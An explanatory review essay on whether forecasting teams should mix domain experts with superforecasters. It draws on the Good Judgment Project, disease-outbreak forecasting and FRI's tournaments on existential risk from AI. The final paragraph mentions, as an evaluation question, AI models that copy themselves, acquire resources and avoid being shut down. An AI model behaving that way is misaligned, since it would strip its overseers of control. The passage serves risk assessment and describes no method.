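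*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a prediction market or to give probabilities in polls, alone or in teams. Over two years and 261 events, market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But team polls were more accurate than the market when an algorithm gave more weight to recent forecasts and accurate forecasters, then recalibrated the result. Their advantage was largest early in questions that stayed open for a long time. Kokotajlo quotes a claim that markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%. The two results may be compatible if that claim rests on a simpler way of combining the teams' forecasts.

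The teams won partly because of how the market was designed. In the 2017 comparison, traders had to wait for someone else to take the other side of a trade. Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to this kind of market or to one where an automated trader always quoted a price. On 147 questions, the automated market scored 0.211 and the other scored 0.245 (lower is better). The automated market's advantage was clearest on questions that attracted few traders. In the project's fourth year, its teams beat automated markets by about 0.015, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

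Extremizing the elite market's prices by the amount that had worked best the year before improved its score from 0.173 to 0.161, close to the elite teams' 0.156. Superforecasters who saw only each other's trades therefore did about as well, as a crowd, as those who talked. This evidence is weaker than the rest because assignment was not random. Of the 107 people who had been in elite teams the year before, 85 chose to stay in them. The comparison could also have missed a moderate difference.

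Mixed teams of experts and generalists may need discussion even if superforecasters don't. Superforecasters can look up much of the same public information and interpret it similarly. An engineer who knows why a benchmark is misleading can move a market price, but an economist can't learn from the price what the engineer knows or how it bears on jobs.

In the fourth year, the team algorithm gave the most accurate person in the ordinary teams about 16 times as much weight as a person of median accuracy. It also used scores on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, but these mattered much less. An AI researcher with no forecasting record could not start with nearly as much influence as the most accurate forecaster.

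### Accurate members and productive conversations

A *Scientific American* account of the market experiment called the participants "non-experts", but many were highly educated. Nearly two thirds of those in the 2014 paper had some postgraduate training. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) studied 743 participants, who made more than 150,000 forecasts, and found that the more accurate ones tended to have higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open-minded habits of thought. Kokotajlo reports that a model combining such traits with training, teamwork and effort had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, about the same as the correlation between a person's scores in successive years.

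Political knowledge is the trait closest to domain expertise, so this finding supports recruiting people who know the subject. But the analysis compared individuals, so it gives no reason to mix experts with people who know less. A team of twelve knowledgeable people might do better than a team of one expert and eleven generalists, or it might do worse if the twelve had learned the same things from the same sources.

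Horowitz and colleagues studied teams more directly by analyzing the comments that forecasters wrote in the second and third years to explain their predictions. Members of elite teams wrote more and longer comments and were more likely to keep commenting after their first one. In a typical elite team, the most active member posted about four times as often as the average member. In ordinary teams, on around half of the questions, the most active member posted at least eight times as often as the average member. Teams in which more members commented were more accurate, even after adjusting for training and elite status, but the benefit leveled off once about 40% of members commented.

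They also used a statistical model to sort the words in the comments into 45 topics. In elite teams, forecasts tended to be more accurate when a comment both referred to teammates' work and contained analysis, such as a discussion of sources or probabilistic reasoning like estimating base rates. The result for sources is reasonably clear, but the result for probabilistic reasoning is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Neither pattern appeared in ordinary teams.

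Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work is observational. People may comment more because they already understand a question, so requiring everyone to comment would not necessarily make a team more accurate. Their conclusion that teams "far outperformed" individuals fits the elite teams, but in their data ordinary teams were only slightly ahead of people working alone.

Conditions in these teams were unusually favorable to open argument. Members went by usernames unless they chose otherwise, nobody was in charge, and everyone could see how accurate their teammates had been. A team could therefore identify its better forecasters without knowing anyone's profession. A panel of AI experts and generalists usually starts with known credentials and no accuracy scores. The generalists may then defer too quickly, or the credentials may help them judge whose technical claims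 to trust. We can't tell from the project's experiments which effect would be larger.

Homogeneous teams can also create some disagreement on purpose. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that it had become common on superforecasters' forums to appoint a "red team" to find arguments against whatever the group seems to believe. This may uncover a weak argument, but the red team's members still have the same background as everyone else.

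### Experiments that varied the mixture

Keck and Tang (2020) varied the makeup of groups in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, but they averaged separate answers from participants who never talked to each other. In their first experiment, 152 people at a European university estimated the dates of 40 historical events. Some had seven seconds per question and were told to rely on intuition. Others had unlimited time and were told to reason carefully, and a control group had unlimited time and no such instructions. The researchers then drew thousands of groups at random and measured how far each group's average estimate was from the correct date.

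Groups of 48 analytical thinkers missed by an average of 88 years, groups of 48 intuitive thinkers by 82, and control groups by 79. Groups of 24 analytical and 24 intuitive thinkers missed by 52. Errors were more likely to cancel in the mixed groups because the correlation between the errors of an analytical and an intuitive thinker was −0.03, compared with 0.18 for two analytical thinkers and 0.07 for two intuitive thinkers.

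In the second experiment, 98 people forecast the probabilities of a win, draw or loss in each of the 48 group matches at the 2018 soccer World Cup. Groups of 31 had a Brier score, summed over the three outcomes, of 0.75 if everybody had thought in the same way, whether intuitively or analytically, and 0.69 if the group was mixed (lower is better). Keck and Tang also found an advantage for mixed groups in a third study, in which 3,695 people guessed individuals' weights from photographs.

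The mixed groups beat the better homogeneous group of the same size, which is the right kind of comparison. But the case favored mixing because intuitive and analytical thinkers were about equally accurate as individuals, so combining them did little to lower average skill. Experts and superforecasters may differ more in accuracy, and they differ in what they know as well as in how they think. Group size also mattered. In the first experiment, a mixed pair was only about 8 years more accurate than two analytical thinkers, a gap that could be due to chance.

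Other differences between people may not help at all. *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds* used simulations and surveys to find when social diversity improves a small crowd's average estimate. Social identity has to have at least a moderate effect on people's judgments, and the groups' average estimates have to fall on opposite sides of the truth. The same conditions should apply to differences in profession.

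The IARPA tournament included some groups with varied expertise. University of Melbourne researchers on one of the competing teams had participants discuss questions, justify their estimates and rate the information that others shared. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* describes participants whose relevant expertise ranged from self-taught upward. It uses their forecasts to compare formulas for combining judgments, not groups with different mixtures of members. The same records might allow a comparison of groups if they show who was in each one and what each person knew, but without random assignment it would be hard to tell the effect of the mixture from the effect of having better members.

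## Experts and generalist forecasters compared outside AI

The gain from mixing two groups of forecasters depends partly on the gap in their accuracy. If the better group has a mean squared error of 0.15 and the other has 0.23, an equal mix beats the better group only if the average product of their errors is below 0.11. If the errors are 0.207 and 0.23, the average product only has to be below about 0.195, which is much easier to achieve. The two pairs of numbers come from competing interpretations of the best-known contest between generalists and experts.

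### The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%

In November 2013, David Ignatius wrote in the *Washington Post* that the top forecasters in the IARPA tournament had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data. The source usually cited is an unpublished 2015 paper by IARPA program manager Seth Goldstein and colleagues. It compares the Good Judgment Project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where government analysts traded play points on a classified network, on 139 questions that ran from the fall of 2013 to the early summer of 2014. About 4,300 people used that market between 2010 and 2020 (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022, *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*). The project's best method scored 0.15 and the analysts' market scored 0.23 (lower is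 better), a difference of 34.7% based on the unrounded scores.

*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review by Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the research consultancy Arb, explains why this was not a fair contest between two groups of people. The project's score came from an algorithm called All Surveys Logit, which took the volunteers' most recent forecasts, gave more weight to volunteers with good records, relevant expertise and promising psychological profiles, and extremized the result. Goldstein and colleagues chose it afterwards as the most accurate of about twenty methods, although several others came within 2% of it. The only aggregate of the analysts' forecasts was a market price. The algorithm beat that market, but a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the market.

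The project also ran its own market, in which volunteers traded on public information, and it did about as well as the analysts' market. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an article for the think tank IFP, Leech and Yagudin put the volunteers' lead in a fair comparison at 10%, which was not statistically significant.

Both sides also had to correct their descriptions of the winning forecasters. Leech and Yagudin first called them superforecasters, as some of the project's own researchers had in a 2017 article. A commenter pointed out that the pool contained thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, confirmed this in March 2022, and the review now credits the project's best aggregation method instead.

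Two of the company's executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, then published their own clarification and conceded that imprecise language on its website had added to the confusion. They have no data on whether any superforecaster was more accurate than any analyst, and superforecasters had no separate market until the following year. That year, the superforecasters' market and All Surveys Logit did not differ significantly. The executives combine this result with the 34.7% gap from the year before as the closest available comparison between superforecasters and the analysts' market. The comparison is weak because the two results come from different years and questions, and because the lack of a significant difference does not show that two methods are equally good.

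They also doubt that Ignatius got his number from the 139 questions, since fewer than 20% of them had closed when his column appeared. In a comment on the review, Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, said somebody had leaked tournament results to Ignatius early. It is still unclear which results he saw.

Leech and Yagudin are right that the pooling method matters, but they may give it too much credit. Good Judgment researchers make the fairly modest claim in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that the best polls, combined with the best algorithms, often matched or beat markets. Atanasov and colleagues stress that in the tournament's fourth year, choosing an elite crowd made far more difference than choosing between polls and markets.

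In the year of the Goldstein comparison, the superforecasters were in the survey pool, so the project's market presumably contained few of them. If so, comparing the two markets is fair to the analysts but leaves out the best generalists. Tetlock's description, which Kokotajlo quotes, fits this reading. He said the project led the analysts' market by "25 or 30 percent" and that superforecasters led the project's market by about the same margin.

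Ordinary volunteers probably did about as well as the analysts, and superforecasters probably did better than both. But superforecasters were selected for accuracy, so the fair comparison is with the most accurate 2% of analysts, and none of these accounts shows how that group would have done.

### Whether the analysts were experts

Ruhl raised a more basic problem: we don't know how often the intelligence analysts forecast within their specialties. The market covered a wide range of subjects, and participants chose their own questions, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have forecast African politics or the price of the ruble. Even a perfectly fair comparison would therefore not have told us much about domain expertise.

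He also suspects that the analysts trusted secret information too much because it was secret. But such information is sometimes useful. IFP notes that US intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable" in early December 2021 and later "very high", while users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did not put it above 50% until mid-February.

Samotin and colleagues note that the analysts' market did better than traditional intelligence reports. The people who write such reports usually know their subjects well, but the result may not mean that specialists forecast worse, because the reports expressed likelihoods in words and other analysts had to translate them into probabilities. Leech and Yagudin cite an objection by Mandel, who found a correlation of 0.98 between the accuracy of these analysts' translations and the accuracy of their own forecasts. The reports'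 scores may therefore largely reflect which analysts translated them.

Leech found that the main experiment in Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* compared experts with PhDs who forecast events in their own region with experts with PhDs on some other region, whom Tetlock called "dilettantes". Both groups did far better than undergraduates. This is a reason to doubt the value of very narrow specialization. People often remember the book as showing that good generalists match experts, but it provides little evidence about generalists selected for accuracy, because researchers had not yet identified any.

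### Forecasting disease outbreaks

Public health provides a better test. From January 2019 to March 2020, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and Hypermind, a forecasting company, asked volunteers about outbreaks of 19 diseases, including Ebola, influenza and eventually COVID-19. A typical question offered several ranges for the number of cases by a certain date. Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021) analyzed forecasts from 562 people on 61 questions in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*. About 54% of the participants worked in public health and 15% in other health fields. The group also included 132 skilled forecasters whom Hypermind had vetted over several years in its market on politics and business.

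Pooling the forecasts made them much more accurate. On the 54 questions that opened after Hypermind's forecasters joined, the average participant scored 0.466 (lower is better), no better than giving every possible answer the same probability (0.465). The simple average of everyone's forecasts scored 0.331, and only six individuals beat it. An algorithm that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to accurate, active people, then made the combined forecast more extreme, scored 0.245 and beat every individual. But Sell and colleagues did not compare this crowd with equally large crowds of experts or generalists alone, and they list the best mix of participants as a question for further research.

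An extension of the project compared the two groups and found that the experienced forecasters were about 3% more accurate. It was unpublished when Leech and Yagudin reviewed it, and they found no other study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. IFP, citing a talk from Hypermind, adds that experts who were also experienced forecasters did best.

The 217 forecasting problems that IFP describes are probably the same sample as the 61 questions, which had 217 possible answers between them. The answers to one question are not independent, since only one of them can be right. If the gap between the groups' scores had a standard deviation of 0.10 across questions, 61 questions would give a standard error of about 0.013. A 3% lead on a score near 0.24 is only about 0.007, so it is safer to call the result a tie.

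The way participants were selected could have affected the result in either direction. The experts had answered invitations in disease newsletters and professional networks, so they were probably keener on forecasting than most of their colleagues. IFP notes that this may understate the generalists' advantage over ordinary experts. But the generalists had passed years of vetting for accuracy, which the experts had not. The experts' self-selection matters less for judging mixed teams than for judging experts in general, because a team organizer would also recruit experts who were willing to forecast. Hypermind also had an interest in the outcome, since it supplied both the platform and the skilled forecasters.

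When two groups are about equally accurate, averaging their forecasts is likely to help. If one group's mean squared error is 3% higher than the other's, an equally weighted average beats the better group unless the average product of the two groups' errors is at least 98.5% of the better group's mean squared error. The published summaries do not include that product, but it would be that high only if doctors and market traders made almost identical errors.

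### People with both kinds of skill

The project's final leaderboard gives some idea of how people with both kinds of skill did. The group sizes here are calculated from the percentages and counts that Sell and colleagues report, so two are approximate.

| Background | Participants | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Health professional and vetted forecaster | 11 | 2 |
| Health professional only | about 377 | 5 |
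| Vetted forecaster only | 121 | 3 |
| Neither | about 53 | 0 |

People with both skills were far more likely to reach the top ten, and one of them, a public-health professional, came first. But there were only eleven of them, so one more or one fewer in the top ten would change their success rate by nine percentage points. The leaderboard also rewarded time and effort, because participants gained points for each day their forecast beat the median. About half of the participants joined only in July 2019, when the first round of prizes had ended.

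IFP also concludes that training experts in forecasting appears to make them better forecasters than both untrained experts and generalists. The project can't support that conclusion, because nobody assigned experts to training. The experts who were also skilled forecasters had chosen to forecast for years and had done well enough to pass Hypermind's vetting, so they may have been unusually good from the start.

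Leech and Yagudin's review gives a probability of only 33% to a weaker version of the idea, that expertise, basic training and a willingness to forecast regularly may be enough to match the best forecasters. If this is right, training the experts might improve a team as much as adding generalists would. Otherwise, an organizer has to find people who already have both domain expertise and forecasting skill, and they made up only about 2% of the crowd in a contest that recruited heavily from both groups. Asking people how expert they are may not help, since a psychology paper that Yagudin later quoted found self-reported expertise useless for predicting who would be consistently accurate. People's scores on reasoning tests and the way they updated their forecasts were more promising signs.

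### Experts and the public on COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, experts clearly beat people who had neither knowledge of the subject nor a forecasting record. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public in April 2020. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modelers and clinicians whom the researchers had recruited through social media, and only 19 were epidemiologists. Everyone made four predictions for the end of the year. These are the median answers, with the public represented by the top quarter on a numeracy test:

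| Question | Experts | Numerate public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections | 4 million | 800,000 | about 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 30 | about 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 30 | about 4.6 |

(The last three outcomes are themselves estimates, based on fatality rates from Imperial College London.)

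The experts were closer every time, but they were overconfident. Each person also gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. Depending on the question, the experts' ranges contained it 36% to 57% of the time, compared with 10% to 27% for the numerate public. In *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, British healthcare workers also predicted better than other people in March 2020, but still did poorly.

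An equal-weight average of the experts' and the public's median forecasts would have been less accurate than the experts' median on all four questions. On three of them, both medians missed in the same direction. On the fourth, the UK death rate, the outcome was 11.8, between the experts' median of 9.5 and the public's 30. The midpoint, 19.75, is much less accurate than the experts' median because the public's error of 18.2 was far more than three times the experts' error of 2.3. Giving the public a tenth of the weight would have produced 11.55, very close to the outcome, but nobody could have known in April 2020 to choose that weight.

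This is a poor guide to mixing experts with superforecasters, since the public had no forecasting training or track record. *Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022) came closer to testing a real mixed crowd. Its surveys ran between January and June 2021, with 16 infectious-disease experts invited to forecast on Metaculus alongside its regular users. Good Judgment Open users answered the same main questions. However, the study aimed to compare and combine people with computer models, not experts with generalists.

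Codi, Luk and colleagues (2022), in *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures*, pooled the forecasts of 404 people on the two sites with equal weights. The pooled forecast was closer to the truth than 62% of the individual forecasts. Its mean error was 7% on weekly deaths and 33.5% on weekly cases, compared with 10% and 32.8% for a combination of up to 48 computer models. With only six forecasts of each kind, neither difference is strong evidence that one method is more accurate. The invited experts made up at most 4% of the crowd, so equal weighting gave them almost no influence on the pooled forecast.

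In research in Germany, Poland and the UK, people generally beat models at forecasting COVID-19 cases, but a combination of models beat them at forecasting deaths. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, which reviews this work, notes that the pattern stayed the same when researchers counted only self-declared experts. Expertise may therefore make less difference among people who choose to make forecasts than between experts and the public.

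IFP also reports that Metaculus users beat a panel of experts on American cases and deaths. Such comparisons can be inconclusive. In an early attempt included in *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts*, the experts' central estimate was off by a factor of about six, but Metaculus users had answered different questions, so there was no way to tell whether they would have done better.

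### Whether expertise pays more in machine learning

Leech and Yagudin suspect that subject knowledge matters more in complex fields such as machine learning. They suggest looking beyond generalists to capable machine learning professionals who are excited about forecasting, and give this idea a probability of 40%. They argue mainly that people must understand scaling laws (how performance improves with computing power and data) and emerging capabilities before they can predict them. They also think machine learning researchers would be less averse to forecasting if some of the forecasters were their colleagues.

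The argument is strongest for questions that an outsider can't interpret, such as IFP's example of research mathematics. But many AI questions are about when a score will pass a threshold or whether a company will release a product, and a generalist can learn enough to answer those. Epidemiology is also technical, and a group of vetted generalists that included almost no health professionals did about as well as the experts. AI questions that have since resolved provide a more direct test.

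Warren Hatch, president and CEO of Good Judgment Inc., objected in the comments on the review that most of the research it cited did not include superforecasters. Even the Goldstein comparison, which his company had used in its publicity, included only a few dozen of them among thousands of ordinary forecasters. He thinks the best results come from combining superforecasters and experts as much as possible, rather than choosing between them.

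Hatch has a commercial interest in recommending that the two groups be combined. His company sells superforecasters' predictions, and combining them with experts' predictions keeps them useful even where experts are more accurate. As evidence, he linked to articles in *Foreign Affairs* and *War on the Rocks* but gave no accuracy figures. The near tie in disease forecasting makes his advice plausible for subjects where the two groups are about equally good. If machine learning researchers outperformed superforecasters on AI by a gap as large as that between 0.15 and 0.23, an equal mix could easily do worse than the researchers alone.

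## Experts and superforecasters debating AI risk in the same teams

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, tried something close to what Hatch recommends. It put experts and superforecasters in the same teams, gave them months to argue about AI and other threats to humanity, and paid them for persuading each other, but few changed their minds.

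The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. In an overview of the AI results written for FRI, Hadshar reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But her table lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions, so the two numbers are almost certainly swapped, and there were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Only about 30 of the experts specialized in AI. The others worked on nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate or existential risk in general.

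### The four stages

FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, described the design in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up either of superforecasters or of experts from all the fields, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organizers merged these teams so that experts and superforecasters worked together. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. Participants gave reasons for their forecasts throughout, and wrote more than five million words.

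Everyone had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction, with deadlines in 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection of shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI experiment would cost. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and FRI paid cash prizes to the winners. It also set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for people whose short-run forecasts proved accurate.

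FRI recorded forecasts at every stage, so it could see how much people's forecasts changed after they met the other group. But everyone went through the same stages in the same order, so a change in the third stage could have come from the new teammates, the extra weeks of thought or the news.

### Paying people to predict other people's answers

FRI used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Most people alive in 2022 would not live to collect a bonus for being right about 2100, and nobody could collect one for correctly predicting extinction. In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Tetlock (2022) argues for using reciprocal scoring alongside ordinary accuracy scores on subjects where the answers come too late to be useful.

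Each participant gave their own probability and then predicted the superforecasters' and the experts' answers without seeing them. They earned more the closer their predictions were to those answers. The idea is that if you expect a group to weigh the evidence well, your best guess at its answer should be near your best guess at the truth. This method only works with a suitable group. Karger's counterexample is a random person in New York, whose opinion on a complex subject is so unpredictable that the safest guess may be 50%.

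Reciprocal scoring has some experimental support. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a study in which he and his colleagues gave 1,500 members of the public questions that would soon resolve. One group had no financial incentive, one was paid for accuracy, and one was paid for predicting what superforecasters would say (reciprocal scoring). The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid group. This shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as ordinary scoring on short-run questions, but it can't show that superforecasters' opinions are a good target for questions about 2100.

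The method doesn't reward knowledge that other people lack, which is a problem for mixed teams. Suppose an engineer has good reasons, unknown to the others, to put a risk at 10% but expects superforecasters to say 0.5%. The engineer earns most by predicting 0.5%, and gets no reward for the knowledge that justified the invitation. FRI avoided part of this problem by asking separately for people's own beliefs, and its headline figures come from those answers. Karger is clear that nobody was paid for the accuracy of those figures, although Hadshar calls the long-run forecasts incentivized.

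The people who were best at predicting what others would say gave lower estimates of risk. The median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, both well below their group's overall median. If skill at predicting opinions correlates with skill at predicting events, this favors the lower estimates. However, the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters' advantage also came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community that has discussed forecasts for years. The superforecasters were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say.

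### What the two groups predicted

FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. Hadshar reports these median forecasts for AI as the cause:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
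| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

(The better-known figures of 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts are for extinction by 2100 from any cause.)

In the first stage of the tournament, before participants had talked to each other, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. By the end, the gap had narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6. The ratio between the medians shrank much less, from 12 to about 8. All of the narrowing came from a drop in the experts' median, since the superforecasters' median also fell slightly.

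Karger doesn't put much weight on the change. It is statistically significant by a conventional test if the forecasts are treated as independent, but they weren't, because the forecasters had spent weeks arguing in teams. He also thinks the experts may have been reacting to growing public attention to AI safety rather than to the superforecasters' arguments.

Even so, it would make a large difference to a pooled forecast. A simple average of the two groups' medians fell from 3.25% to 1.7% over the tournament, almost entirely because of the experts. With probabilities this small, the result also depends heavily on the formula. A geometric mean, which averages the ratios instead of the differences, gives 1.1% for the final medians. If the superforecasters' final median had been a hundred times lower, the simple average would have fallen only to 1.5%, while the geometric mean would have fallen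 to 0.1%. Anyone who wants one number from such a team has to choose between these formulas, and there are no past extinctions to test them on.

The wording of the question may matter even more. FRI put similar questions to several hundred members of the public. Their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, which is between the medians of the two groups in the tournament. When the researchers showed the same people the known probabilities of some rare events, the median fell to one in 30 million. Follow-up work found that several people were choosing the lowest probability on the list. FRI hadn't repeated the test on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview. An FRI employee, commenting on FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, guessed that they would be less affected, because the experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to thinking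 in probabilities. That seems likely, but even a far smaller effect could account for an eightfold gap.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Several participants blamed the format in their comments on the announcement. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. They described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another had never had a really productive disagreement in a comment thread and kept wanting to set up calls. The timing can't have helped, because when the two groups met, people had already been forecasting for months and no longer had to post on the forum.

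Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, thought that some were excellent and that others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. But according to the announcement, few minds changed even among the most active participants, so low effort can't be the main reason people kept their views. The Good Judgment Project's elite teams also communicated in written comments and were very accurate, but their questions resolved within months. A superforecaster in the tournament who doubted an expert's judgment about 2100 had no scores to check it against.

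Many participants also dropped out, including 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts according to one commenter. The medians count 88 superforecasters, so they apparently include the last forecasts of people who had dropped out. Anyone who left before the third stage had no chance to learn from the other group, so attrition may have hidden some persuasion. Karger accepts that this is a serious problem for measuring changes of mind, but he suspects that those who left would not have moved much anyway. The participants who stayed active also moved little, which is some evidence for his view.

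Distrust probably mattered more. Karger recalls an expert who based a forecast on *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over about a century. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence, and the discussion made no progress. Some participants on each side thought the other side knew little about machine learning. One participant wondered whether people had become more stubborn because they identified strongly with their first teams. If so, the order of the stages was a mistake, because FRI had given each group time to form a shared view before it met the other.

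The way FRI recruited its experts affects the size of the gap but doesn't explain why the gap lasted. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided who counted as an expert. Karger calls the result a convenience sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the announcement said it was odd for a busy expert to sign up for four months of debate about the end of the world, so those who did may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Both points suggest that a broader sample of experts would have been less worried.

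But there was also selection in the other direction. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong, and the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks. It's hard to say which effects were larger.

The forecasts also suggest that participants brought different assumptions about how fragile the world is. Those who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease too. Nuclear experts gave extinction from nuclear war a probability about seven times higher than superforecasters did, which is close to the ratio between experts and superforecasters on AI. So the gap on AI is unlikely to be mainly due to superforecasters' ignorance of machine learning. Both groups put the probability of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, which have historical rates to start from,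 at about 0.004%.

Agreement about the pace of AI would not have settled the matter either. Hadshar reports that 78 superforecasters and about 20 AI experts answered conditional questions after the tournament. Without any condition, their median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.225% and 2% respectively, a ratio of about nine. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, the medians were 1% and 6%, a ratio of six. Assuming economic growth of more than 15% in a single year, they were 1% and 3%, a ratio of three. Different expectations about progress therefore seem to explain part of the disagreement, but the two groups still disagreed a good deal about what would happen after that progress.

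In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), tournament researchers Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues argue that the lack of movement makes more sense if people were looking for evidence that confirmed their views than if they were weighing evidence methodically. Looking for confirmation is easier when no outcome will prove them wrong. In support, the researchers point out that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

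The pattern in the forecasts also has an innocent explanation, which Karger gave in the interview. An exponential curve looks almost flat near its beginning, so a person who expects explosive progress and a person who expects very little can honestly make similar forecasts for the next two years. It is harder to explain this way why people misjudged each other's views, though the reason may only be that worried people mostly know other worried people.

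The two groups agreed on some priorities. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both gave AI the largest share. So a mixed team could have given a funder fairly clear advice without agreeing on a probability.

### Eight more weeks with 22 people

FRI had expected discussion to bring the groups' views closer together, according to Morris, who wrote up the institute's plans after the tournament. To find out whether the tournament's format had prevented this, FRI ran a much more intensive study on AI alone in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full results. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), by Rosenberg and Karger, is the journal version.

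The researchers chose 22 people for their opposing views. The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had given very low estimates in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were all domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended them, partly to answer the complaint that the tournament's experts had not represented the case for concern well. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

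The skeptics and the concerned group forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning either human extinction or a collapse of civilization lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%.

The skeptics may have had little to do with even the concerned group's five-point drop. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, six members of the group lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4. People who give extreme estimates are also likely to give more moderate ones when asked again, because some of their first answers were unusually extreme by chance.

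The two groups could summarize each other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys, so the institute thinks it unlikely that they had merely misunderstood each other. Participants also hardly changed their views despite having calls, moderators, a single topic and far more time than in the tournament, which weakens the argument that the tournament's format prevented agreement.

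### The search for questions that would settle it

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. An invented example shows how such a question can reduce a disagreement. A concerned expert thinks there is a 25% chance of catastrophe and a 50% chance that evaluators will find a certain dangerous ability in AI systems by 2030. Her estimate of catastrophe would rise to 35% if they found it and fall to 15% if they didn't. A skeptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the chance of the discovery at 10%. His estimate of catastrophe would rise to 5.5% if they found the ability and fall to 0.5% if they didn't.

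The gap between them is now 24 points. It will grow to 29.5 points if evaluators find the ability and shrink to 14.5 if they don't. If the real chance that they find it is 30%, halfway between the two estimates, the expected gap is 19 points, so answering the question should close about a fifth of the disagreement.

That reduction comes entirely from their different views on how likely the discovery is. If they agreed on its probability, the average gap they should expect afterwards would equal their current gap, unless one side's estimate would pass the other's. A good crux therefore has to be a short-run question on which the two sides already disagree, and such questions proved scarce. Morris notes that experts and superforecasters in the tournament gave similar answers to many short-run questions while disagreeing strongly about the risks those questions were meant to help predict.

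The collaboration tested around 40 questions. The best one for reducing the gap in participants' estimates of catastrophe was whether METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of participants, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. The skeptics put the chance of a positive finding at about 1%, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%.

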